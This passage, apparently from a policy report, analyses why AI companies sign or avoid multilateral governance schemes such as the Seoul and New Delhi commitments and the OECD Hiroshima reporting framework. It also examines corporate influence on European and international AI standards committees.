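The New Delhi commitments are much lighter. The usage findings are meant to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs and productivity. Companies also agreed to work with governments and local groups on datasets for language testing. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) cites Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying that delegates talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control over AI, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

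Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) approves of the language testing because it addresses a definite problem, but objects to the usage data. The article argues that measuring AI after deployment treats deployment as inevitable and draws attention away from whether and where anyone should use AI. This criticism comes from the public's side, but it also suggests why companies found the promise easy to accept. Publishing usage data requires little from a developer and keeps the discussion on how to manage AI's spread.

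The light pledge may lead to a more demanding one. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through established channels such as the Hiroshima framework, which is more demanding. According to club theory, steps like this make cautious firms wary of a sponsor.

### Whether lighter texts draw more firms

The totals do not support another prediction of club theory, that weaker rules attract more members. UNESCO's general agreement drew eight signatories and the light New Delhi text drew 13, while the demanding Seoul text drew 16 and later 20. The Hiroshima framework, which calls for the most disclosure, drew 25 reports. But these totals are hard to compare because each scheme had a different pool of eligible firms, and the sponsors may have put very different amounts of effort into recruiting.

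A fairer comparison counts how many of the firms that accepted the harder Seoul text also accepted the easier New Delhi one. Seven of the 20 Seoul signatories are among the 11 that The Asia Group names for New Delhi: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even if the two unidentified New Delhi signatories had both signed in Seoul, at least 11 of the 20 did not sign in New Delhi, so an easier text was not enough to bring them in.

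Distance from the event does not explain all of these absences either. Mistral's chief executive argued in a keynote in New Delhi that every organisation needs control over the AI it depends on. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, announced a supercomputer project with Indian partners, and Nvidia had joint ventures to announce. None of the three is among the 11 names, and at most two of them can have signed.

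Which country hosts seems to matter more than how strict the text is. Four of the 11 named New Delhi signatories are Indian, and none of those four had signed in Seoul. Two of the original 16 signatories in Seoul were South Korean. A host government knows its national firms, can easily invite them and wants them to take part, and the firms have good reason to accept. This is mild home-government pressure, although an invitation without any pressure would produce the same result.

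Foreign firms may also want the host's goodwill. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and said India had become its second-largest market. OpenAI became the first customer of a new data centre business run by Tata Consultancy Services, and Google restated its plan for a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. The decision rule's term for government favour should therefore include the governments of countries where a firm wants to sell. But commercial interest alone does not predict who signs, since Nvidia and G42 also had business in India but did not sign.

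Some signatories were already doing what they promised, which is the selection effect that signalling theory predicts. At the summit, Cohere's research arm launched models that cover more than 70 languages, Sarvam launched models for 22 Indian languages, and Anthropic announced work with three Indian organisations on locally relevant tests. Signing the language commitment therefore required almost no extra effort from these firms.

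### American firms and their government

The United States has been openly hostile to some of these bodies, so American companies should be a good test of how pressure from a firm's home government affects which bodies it joins. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries endorsed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The American government warned that regulation could slow innovation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Britain, by contrast, thought the statement was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security, according to Singh and colleagues.

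The refusal in Paris had no visible effect on American companies. The statement was for governments, so no firm had to choose whether to sign it. Nvidia and Magic had joined the Seoul commitments only days earlier, after the new administration took office. The UK government's page on those commitments lists the February 2025 additions and no withdrawals. The lack of withdrawals is weak evidence that firms are still committed, since a firm can ignore a pledge without asking anyone to remove its name.

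A year later the United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration, along with China and about 90 other countries and organisations. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. DGA Group reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons" and that outside pressure appears to have softened some provisions.

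Six American companies signed the New Delhi commitments on 19 February, the day before Michael Kratsios of the White House gave his speech against global governance of AI. The US government itself endorsed the main declaration, so the companies were not defying their government by signing. The same is true of the earlier texts, because the United States had endorsed the declaration that governments issued in Seoul and belongs to the G7, which wrote the Hiroshima code. None of these cases shows what an American company would do if a multilateral body asked it to sign something its government had refused.

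UNESCO comes closest to such a case. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave the organisation, with effect from 31 December 2026. The withdrawal cannot explain why Google or OpenAI did not sign in February 2024, when the country was still a member. A more useful test will be whether Microsoft, Salesforce and Mastercard keep working with UNESCO after the withdrawal. If they do, that would count against home-government pressure as a main cause.

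The co-chairs' count of more than 1,000 organisations at the UN's 2026 Global Dialogue covers every kind of body outside government, so it does not show which American firms came or whether any stayed away. The AI for Good Global Commission is a better guide because its members are known by name. American technology executives joined it five months after the Kratsios speech. The Indian industrialists Mukesh Ambani and Sunil Bharti Mittal joined as well, according to Free Press Journal's *Mukesh Ambani, Sunil Mittal Join Global AI Commission* (2026). The Americans evidently did not read their government's position as a ban on taking part in a UN-backed forum, at least one that asks for no commitments.

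In late September 2026, President Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House, and six executives signed a voluntary accord on safety standards, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. They agreed to internal and external audits and to board oversight. The companies therefore accepted outside checks from their own government that neither UNESCO nor the New Delhi hosts had asked for.

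That is consistent with pressure from home governments, but also with other explanations. The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, so a company might have signed to influence the eventual rules or to make them seem unnecessary. Some executives who attended did not sign, so even a president's personal invitation did not bring in every firm.

American companies have also kept signing commitments abroad. LaCasse (2026) reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the firms that accepted the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026. The principles are ten general commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI. The negotiations began after King Charles III invited companies to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit,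 drafted the text. No group of governments runs this scheme, so it is not a multilateral body. But it suggests that the largest American developers will accept a general text from almost any respectable sponsor, so UNESCO's short list of firms looks more like a result of whom it approached, or of how little they valued its name.

### Chinese firms

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign in Seoul, while leading Western developers joined almost as a group. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the Chinese total to three of 20 signatories. Alibaba, one of China's largest developers, has not joined. That firms from the same country made different choices about the same text is evidence against home-government pressure as a complete explanation. Chinese officials may have had no strong view and left the decision to each company.

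New Delhi seems different because all the Chinese firms were absent. An objection to the declaration doesn't explain this, since China's government endorsed it. Possible reasons are that the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year and that India is a strategic rival of China. DGA Group found the absence odd commercially, since Chinese laboratories lead in the open models that many developing countries want. Whatever the cause, it affected all the Chinese companies, as a government's preference or a national holiday would.

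Chinese companies do take part in international AI safety work when a Chinese-led organisation runs it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Ant Group and the security company 360 are listed among the contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). One of the report's co-leads works at the University of Cambridge, and a member of the British Standards Institution contributed, so the project is not purely domestic. However, contributing does not oblige a company to do anything, and the list of contributors includes people who only commented on the text. Alibaba has a "No" in all three columns of the table, but a company can be active in AI governance without appearing on any of those lists.

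### Companies outside the frontier group

Most companies that use AI have never been invited to a summit, so the relevant question for them is whether they publicly follow any framework. The best data come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers chose large firms in each sector, took more firms from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, and added some companies that investors had nominated. A language model then searched the companies' public documents and filled in a survey form only where it found explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

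Thirteen per cent of companies, roughly 390, said they followed a formal AI governance framework. The report also gives 28.7% in one place, but that figure is inconsistent with its sector results and its statement that nearly nine in ten companies named no framework. The share following a framework was 34.4% in communication services, 26.6% in information technology, 24.1% in finance and 2.9% in energy. Many more companies, 43.7%, had an AI strategy or guidelines.

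Of the companies that followed a framework, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, and nearly half of those operated outside the EU. Another 12% cited a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and 10% cited ISO/IEC standards. The survey also offered UNESCO's Recommendation, the OECD principles and the G7's Hiroshima process as answers. All three ranked below the ISO/IEC standards, so each was cited by fewer than about 40 of the 2,972 companies. UNESCO's Recommendation ranked this low even though UNESCO had helped to design the survey around it.

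The EU's AI Act is a law, so companies that cite it may only be preparing to comply, and their citations don't show that they want to join multilateral bodies. The comparison still bears on the four explanations, because companies outside the frontier group mostly cite the text that could cause them to lose money or market access. If reputation alone were a strong motive, more of them would claim to follow UNESCO's or the OECD's principles, which would take almost no money or effort.

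The 13% figure probably understates what companies do, because the researchers counted silence as insufficient information, and a firm may follow a framework without mentioning it. This undercount matters less for judging reputation than conduct, since a firm gains no credit for following principles in private. UNESCO offers some publicity to companies that cooperate. Telefónica, which signed in 2024, appears in three of the report's eight case studies. But so does the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, which is not among the eight signatories, so a company could get the same publicity without signing.

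## Why firms reported to the OECD and why others did not

Signatory lists show who joined but not why. For the Hiroshima reporting framework, researchers have interviewed employees who wrote the reports and surveyed people whose organisations never filed one. This is the most direct evidence of why firms join or avoid any multilateral AI body, although most of it comes from firms that took part.

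### What a firm takes on when it reports

The framework is a questionnaire with 39 questions in seven parts, which cover risk identification, risk management and security, what the firm publishes about its models, internal governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and work for the public good. Firms may write as much or as little as they like and may mark a question as not applicable. The OECD publishes every answer in full under the firm's name.

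According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that a firm is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true; the firm itself attests that they are. The firm must report again within 12 months. The OECD may remove a firm from its website if the firm lets its report lapse or acts in a way that contradicts the report.

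Organisations can report only if they come from an OECD or GPAI member country or from a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI principles, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology. This rule excluded firms from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which both signed in Seoul, therefore could not have reported.

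Business at OECD, the federation that represents companies at the OECD, supported the framework but did not tell its members to use it. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), published the day before the first deadline, described the framework as a promising potential tool and noted that firms report "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations". The federation also hoped for more compatible rules across countries. If the framework leads to such rules, firms that never file will benefit as much as those that do, so they have some reason to free-ride.

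### Whom the reports are for

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with 11 of the 19 organisations that had filed Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports by the end of April 2025. Seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and was usually with the person who had drafted the report. Interviewees spoke anonymously and not on their company's behalf. The researchers could not interview the other eight organisations in time, in some cases because nobody replied.

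The interviewees' motives depended on whom they were writing for.

| Audience | Who they are | What the firm hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | G7 and OECD officials | Visibility in AI governance, alignment with international norms |
| Policymakers | Ministries, regulators, legislators | Trust, and influence over future rules |
| Business partners | Corporate clients, outside developers | Clearer contracts, clarity about who answers for which risk |
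| General public | Consumers, shareholders, students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand |
| The firm's own staff | Employees | A shared understanding of how the firm governs AI |

The table shows that different firms filed the same questionnaire for different reasons, and that influence and reputation both played a part. The researchers did not publish how many firms had each motive, so the table cannot show which mattered most.

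Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) describes a University of Tokyo event in November 2025 at which several firms publicly explained why they had reported. Miho Naganuma of NEC spoke most clearly about wanting to shape the agenda. NEC expected the discussions in the Hiroshima process to line up with later Japanese policy, and wanted industry's views included in the design from the start. Muneki Nemoto of NTT said the company had received more inquiries from global companies and institutional investors since it began to publicise its work, but gave no figures.

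Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models, said it reported partly because some of its clients care about risk management, and it could point them to a report in a format that other countries recognise. It also valued the chance to be heard alongside much larger developers. Its account appears in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for prospective reporters.

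Many interviewees stressed the internal benefits of reporting. At Rakuten, writing the report gave separate departments a common picture of what the company was doing with AI. But a benefit that a firm discovers while writing a report can't explain why it decided to report. Naohiro Furukawa of ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, said that working through the questions helped him notice things the company had overlooked, but that a key reason it took part was an invitation from Arisa Ema, who led the Tokyo study.

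The researchers were therefore involved in the reporting process they studied. Ema's laboratory helps firms to file, and Ema was also affiliated with Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body. Japanese officials attended the November event and a June consultation where the researchers presented their findings. Companies speaking in front of officials have good reason to emphasise responsibility and little reason to complain about official pressure.

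The Japanese government encouraged firms to report. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2025) named the seven Japanese companies that had agreed to take part, and all seven filed in April. Ema suggested that a mention on the ministry's website could be an incentive. Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, makes companies responsible for transparency. Reporting to the OECD does not satisfy that law, but it helps a firm prepare for it. Nobody at the event described a penalty for staying out, so if this was pressure from the home government, it took the form of small rewards.

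### The objection to rankings

At the June consultation, the researchers presented a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. Most of the interviewees attended, along with officials and academics, and some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple scores could discourage firms from reporting, and that firms should get credit for the effort of disclosing.

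Rankings could well be unfair. TELUS Digital, the IT services arm of the Canadian telecoms company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. A scoring system that treated those sections as blank would penalise it for the business it is in. But a firm with weak practices would also object to a ranking, and could give the same reason in public. The meeting's rules barred attributing remarks to participants, so outsiders can't tell whether the objections came from such firms.

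In signalling theory, a careful firm should welcome a fair comparison because it lets the firm stand out. A firm that opposes ranking gets credit only for appearing on the list, and Bogen and colleagues point out that this credit is necessarily small. A firm gains little reputation from practices that readers cannot compare with a competitor's, but it may resist any comparison that would expose its gaps. Under the current arrangement, a thorough report and a vague one earn the same place on the OECD's website.

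### What put firms off

Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and held interviews. Unlike the Tokyo researchers, they sought views from outside the group that had filed, including from organisations that knew the framework well but had not used it. Nine of the 24 reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each.

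The survey is a weaker source than its size suggests. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and the largest group of respondents was other researchers. The published findings combine everyone's answers and do not explain why any particular company was absent. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon Web Services. Still, the study identifies four obstacles.

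One reason some firms did not report was the work involved. Because the questions are open-ended, a firm has to decide what to cover and in how much detail, and smaller firms may lack the staff for this. Larger firms have to coordinate across departments. At Fujitsu, one employee had to reconcile the priorities of the research, ethics, quality and security departments and of the overseas offices. Several Japanese firms told the Tokyo researchers that explaining the exercise to their own colleagues was hard, and the first deadline came just after the end of the Japanese financial year. But the work can also be light. KDDI had ChatGPT draft its answers from material it had already published, then checked them by hand. Three organisations with fewer than ten employees filed reports, so staff time cannot explain why a company as large as Meta did not.

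Awareness was low as well. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Companies that build products on other firms' models often did not know about it or thought it was meant only for the developers of those models.

The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, one focused on particular models, and ten did some of both. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Most did not clearly separate what the firm already did from what it planned, and few gave figures such as error rates.

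The rewards for reporting were weak. The OECD's invitation, *Complete the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework by 15 April 2025* (2025), offered firms the chance to contribute to transparency, share their methods and learn from their peers, none of which brings in revenue. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers should consider the reports when they award contracts or funding. One Tokyo interviewee thought that recognition from shareholders and institutional investors would be a strong motive, if it came.

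### The firms that helped write the questions

Cost and ignorance poorly explain why some firms that helped write the reporting questions did not report. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, 17 organisations sat on the task force that informed the framework. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them had filed a report by late 2025. Most of the developers and deployers in the Partners Community, a group of companies and international organisations that publicly support the process, had filed one.

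The exact count is seven of the 17, or eight if Google's report also covers Google DeepMind, which the OECD lists separately. OpenText, a Canadian software company, has since filed a report. Counting Google DeepMind, that makes nine of 17 on the OECD's list of reports as of 30 November 2026.

But the 17 include three organisations that are not companies: the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, France's national metrology laboratory and SaferAI, a nonprofit. They had less reason to report on their own AI systems. Excluding them and counting Google and DeepMind as one leaves 13 companies, eight of which have filed.

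| Company on the task force | First report | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2025 | Yes |
| Google, including DeepMind | April 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | Yes |
| NEC | April 2025 | Yes |
| NTT | April 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | October 2025 | No |
| OpenText | 2026 | Yes |
| Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI | None | No |

The gap between drafting and reporting is smaller than "fewer than half" suggests. Five companies helped with the drafting but did not report: two American, two Italian and one French. None of the five seems to have explained its absence publicly, so any explanation has to be inferred from how they and the other drafters behaved.

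Some firms may have joined the task force only to shape the questions, with no intention of answering them. That would explain why these five did not file, but it fits the other eight poorly, especially NEC, which wanted influence and filed anyway. Firms that helped draft the questions were also far more likely to report than AI companies in general, nearly all of which have never filed, though firms that volunteer for a task force are probably more interested to begin with.

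Reporting can also give a firm influence. In its statement for the 2025 handbook, Microsoft proposed separate sets of questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and the OECD adopted that division in 2026. Others had asked for something similar, so Microsoft was not solely responsible, but a firm that wants a say in later versions has good reason to keep reporting. No public record shows which organisation proposed which question, so it is impossible to tell whether the five absent companies got the wording they wanted.

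**Legal caution.** Company lawyers could object to several of the reporting terms. The firm attests that its answers are accurate, the OECD does not screen or redact them, and the firm alone is responsible for whatever it reveals. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting of government AI safety institutes, proposes that agencies and courts should act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in reports. American consumer protection law uses the same phrase.

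The risk of lawsuits does not seem to have decided which firms reported. It should have kept the large American developers out, but Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each filed twice, and three of the five drafters that have not filed are European. Neither study lists fear of lawsuits among the obstacles it found, although the Tokyo researchers spoke only to firms that had already accepted the risk.

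Legal caution may have had more effect on what firms wrote than on whether they reported. Bogen and colleagues observe that developers under intense public scrutiny may give less detail and refer readers to documents they control. They list Anthropic's first report at 10 pages, against 22 for MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees. Length is a crude measure, though, and Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages. A firm that repeats what it has already published adds little to its liability, so its lawyers have less reason to object. KDDI similarly avoided confidentiality problems by drafting its report only from public sources.

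A developer that already publishes a safety framework and is preparing documents for the EU's AI Act may see no point in completing the OECD's questionnaire as well. The OECD states that a report does not count as compliance with any other scheme. The G7 saw this problem early, and after 20 organisations tested a draft in the summer of 2024, the plan was to map existing frameworks to avoid duplication, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The concern still came up in the Brookings study more than a year later.

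The firms with the most existing paperwork were among the first to file. Microsoft, for example, drew on its transparency report, its internal AI standard and its framework for frontier models. Existing documents make the report easier to write but less informative to readers. Microsoft and Google filed even though they also have to deal with the EU's rules, so having to report similar information twice may not explain why Mistral, iGenius and Leonardo, which face those rules at home, did not.

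Amazon's record best fits the explanation that reporting was a low priority. When the framework opened in February 2025, 13 companies had already pledged to report (OECD, 2025). Twelve reported within about a week of the April deadline, but Amazon did not file until the end of October. In May 2026 it pledged to report under the new version, but it had not done so by the end of November, when its earlier report was 13 months old.

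Mistral made the same pledge in May 2026 and had not filed either. Delay is a more natural explanation than refusal, because a company that objected to disclosure on legal grounds would be unlikely to promise it in public. A firm can make a pledge by email, but to file a report it must get several departments to agree on 39 answers (fewer for some firms under the new version) that few customers will read.

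Meta's reasons for not reporting are less clear. It helped write the questions but appears on neither list of pledges, so it may have decided against reporting or never considered the matter important enough to decide. The same is true of Databricks, iGenius and Leonardo.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency (OECD, 2026). Firms now answer questions suited to their role as a model developer, application developer or deployer. The format is simpler, mainly to help small and medium-sized companies, and firms can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue. The questions also cover newer technology, such as AI agents.

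These changes address several of the complaints about cost and unclear questions but do less about weak content. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's 100 largest companies respond to AI risks, considers the new version an improvement but notes that firms still do not have to disclose which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its risk management at length without naming any risks. Such a report is easier to approve internally but less useful to the customers and investors whose interest would make it worth filing.

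Participation grew from 25 reports in the first round, which ran from February to December 2025, to 35 in the 2026 round by 30 November. Sixteen of the 35 came from organisations that had reported before and 19 from new ones. Nine organisations from the first round, including SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Amazon, had not reported again, although three of the nine had first filed in October or November 2025 and were only weeks late.

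| Country | First round (2025) | 2026 round, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France accounts for the entire net increase. Its ten reporters include the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt, but not Mistral. Of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul, six have now reported at least once: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere was the only new reporter among them. Version 2.0 has reached beyond the large model developers, as the OECD wanted, but it has not yet brought in the large developers that were missing.

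The French figures are some of the better evidence that governments affect who joins. Japan started the Hiroshima process and supplied the most reports in the first round. France chaired the G7 when the new version appeared and supplied the most in the second. Since half of those surveyed knew little about the framework, a host government may not need to pressure its national firms, only to tell them that it exists. Italy is a partial exception. It chaired the G7 in 2024 while the task force was at work, but no Italian organisation has ever filed, including the two that helped with the drafting. However, firms could not file until February 2025, after Italy's presidency had ended.

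American firms kept reporting after their government became hostile to global AI governance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce filed again in 2026, some months after Michael Kratsios's speech in New Delhi. The US government had never told companies to avoid the framework, which began as a G7 project with American support. The firms' reports are therefore evidence that a government's general attitude does not determine whether companies take part, but not that companies would ignore a direct instruction.

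More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to use version 2.0, and about 20 of them had filed six months later. In the first round, 12 of the 13 organisations that pledged filed within three months. Those 13 were mostly large companies that had helped to write or test the questionnaire. Many of the later group were small French firms that pledged around the time of a launch event in Paris, where a pledge gave them some publicity before they had written anything.

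## Who sits on AI standards committees

Company staff help write technical standards, which can determine what firms have to do. The Hiroshima questionnaire, by contrast, collects descriptions of firms' existing practices. Standards committees are a good place to test whether influence drives firms' choices, because a seat brings little publicity and commits the firm to nothing.

### How a draft becomes a standard

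A company that takes part through a national standards body pays a membership fee and joins the body's "mirror committee", which agrees the country's position on each draft. The body also appoints the experts who go to the international or European committee.

ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, SC 42, has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study by two Oxford researchers. Its European counterpart is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Both committees draft in working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* explains that in the European groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers, not their countries. A project often starts with no text and an open call for contributions, so a firm with an internal policy on the subject can offer it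 as the first draft. Each group's convener judges when it has reached consensus.

At ISO and IEC the countries then vote on the draft. The process usually takes between 18 and 36 months.

The European route has more stages. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, transparency and human oversight, and it revised the request in 2025 after the AI Act passed. Once JTC 21 finishes a draft, the national bodies open it to public comment, hold a formal vote and ratify the text. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and its own request. Its officials attend the committee's meetings and advise on the law, but they do not draft or vote.

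If the European Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. The standard has no legal effect before publication, and a member state or the European Parliament can still object to it afterwards. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had not yet published a reference to any standard for the AI Act.

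### What a clause is worth

The Act leaves much open. For example, it requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not specify how much risk that is. Providers also assess most high-risk systems themselves. The wording of the standard therefore largely determines which tests a company runs, what it has to document and when it may stop.

A clause in a standard can be a requirement or only a recommendation, and the difference can be expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a draft requires a test costing €100,000 per product. A firm with 40 high-risk products would save €4 million if the committee made the test a recommendation instead. If three full-time experts, costing €600,000 a year in total, raised the chance of that change by 20 percentage points, the firm's expected saving on this clause alone would be €800,000. A firm with one product would expect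 to save only €20,000, less than the cost of one expert. Large firms can therefore have good commercial reasons to fill seats that small firms leave empty, even if they have no plan to dominate the committee.

Wording agreed at ISO or IEC can also benefit firms a second time if European bodies adopt it. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts.

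There was a dispute over whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their use of AI, should serve as the quality management standard that the AI Act calls for. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies and the American side pushed for this. Any company that already followed 42001 would then presumably have done most of the work needed to meet the European standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the text at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the European version.

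But 42001 concerns an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. Unlike the Act, 42001 also defines risk as risk to the organisation, which the same expert said would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping what it could. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

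Companies drafted the starting text at the international committee but did not control the outcome. Some people whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that companies had wanted the delay, though nobody offered proof. Whoever caused it, the EU later postponed the high-risk obligations, which gave every provider more time but meant that small firms waiting for the standards had to wait longer to learn what the law would require.

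### Counting the members

Neither CEN nor CENELEC publishes a list of who sits on JTC 21. Their code of conduct asks experts who use information from meetings not to reveal who the other participants are or whom they work for. The best available count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy and so has an interest in finding such influence.

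Researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom others' posts described as members and a few found through conference biographies and similar pages, for a total of 143 names. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the sample. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29, about a fifth, belonged to none of these groups.

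More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, usually one person per company. Nearly a quarter worked for American ones, which sent more people each. The members included four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google. All four members from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

The researchers could not confirm every membership, and some members do not mention the committee online. Consultants may be more likely to mention it than civil servants, because they use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants do not, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias. The committee had more than 200 registered experts, according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). If there were exactly 200 and all 143 names were correct, the share for companies and consultancies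 could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing members were.

National committees can serve as a check because a few standards bodies publish their members. Corporate Europe Observatory also classified the members on those lists, and Kroet reports the resulting shares of company members in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

| Committee | Members counted | Companies | Academics | Civil society |
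|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (online search) | 143 | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Not stated | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | 50% | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not stated | Not stated |

The company shares in the official lists are close to the one from LinkedIn, so the search method probably doesn't explain the 55% figure. But the same campaigners decided who counted as industry in all four cases.

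The most recent figures on ISO participants are from 2004, before ISO had an AI committee. Industry and consultants then made up half of the participants, and NGOs made up 3%. People who attend both AI committees, SC 42 and JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 is much less diverse.

### The Commission's reply and the Ombudsman's inquiry

In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry supplied most of the experts and called this a "functional feature" of standards, which are highly technical. It added that more people from civil society were taking part than in other product safety work.

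JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Only people with a login to the committee's platform can read the results, and the Commission did not say how many members answered.

The two counts may not conflict as much as they seem. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry. If consultants described themselves as independents in the questionnaire, counting them that way in the Observatory's sample would leave corporations with only 38% of the seats and everyone else with 62%. The disagreement would then be mostly about whom consultants speak for, which is hard to settle because they do not have to name their clients. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several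 people on the committee, and insiders suspect that large companies pay consultants to sit on national bodies in countries where the companies have no office.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes public and improve the balance of interests. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for membership figures and a list of names and employers, and pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice regards harmonised standards as part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

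The Commission answered that it held no official statistics and that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of finished standards was meaningful, but still urged it to press those bodies to be more open and suggested how. The inquiry concerned how well the Commission supervises the process, so the outcome neither confirms nor refutes the claim that large companies dominate it.

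### What insiders report

Membership lists don't show who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. Interviews are the main source on what those people do.

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about whether standards could make language models fairer. Because people who write standards have a stake in them, the sample also included people from rival bodies and from governments and companies that use standards. The study did not set out to measure corporate power, but several interviewees raised it. One said that large technology companies pay experts to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Others said that companies place staff on several national committees, which can shift several countries' votes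 at once.

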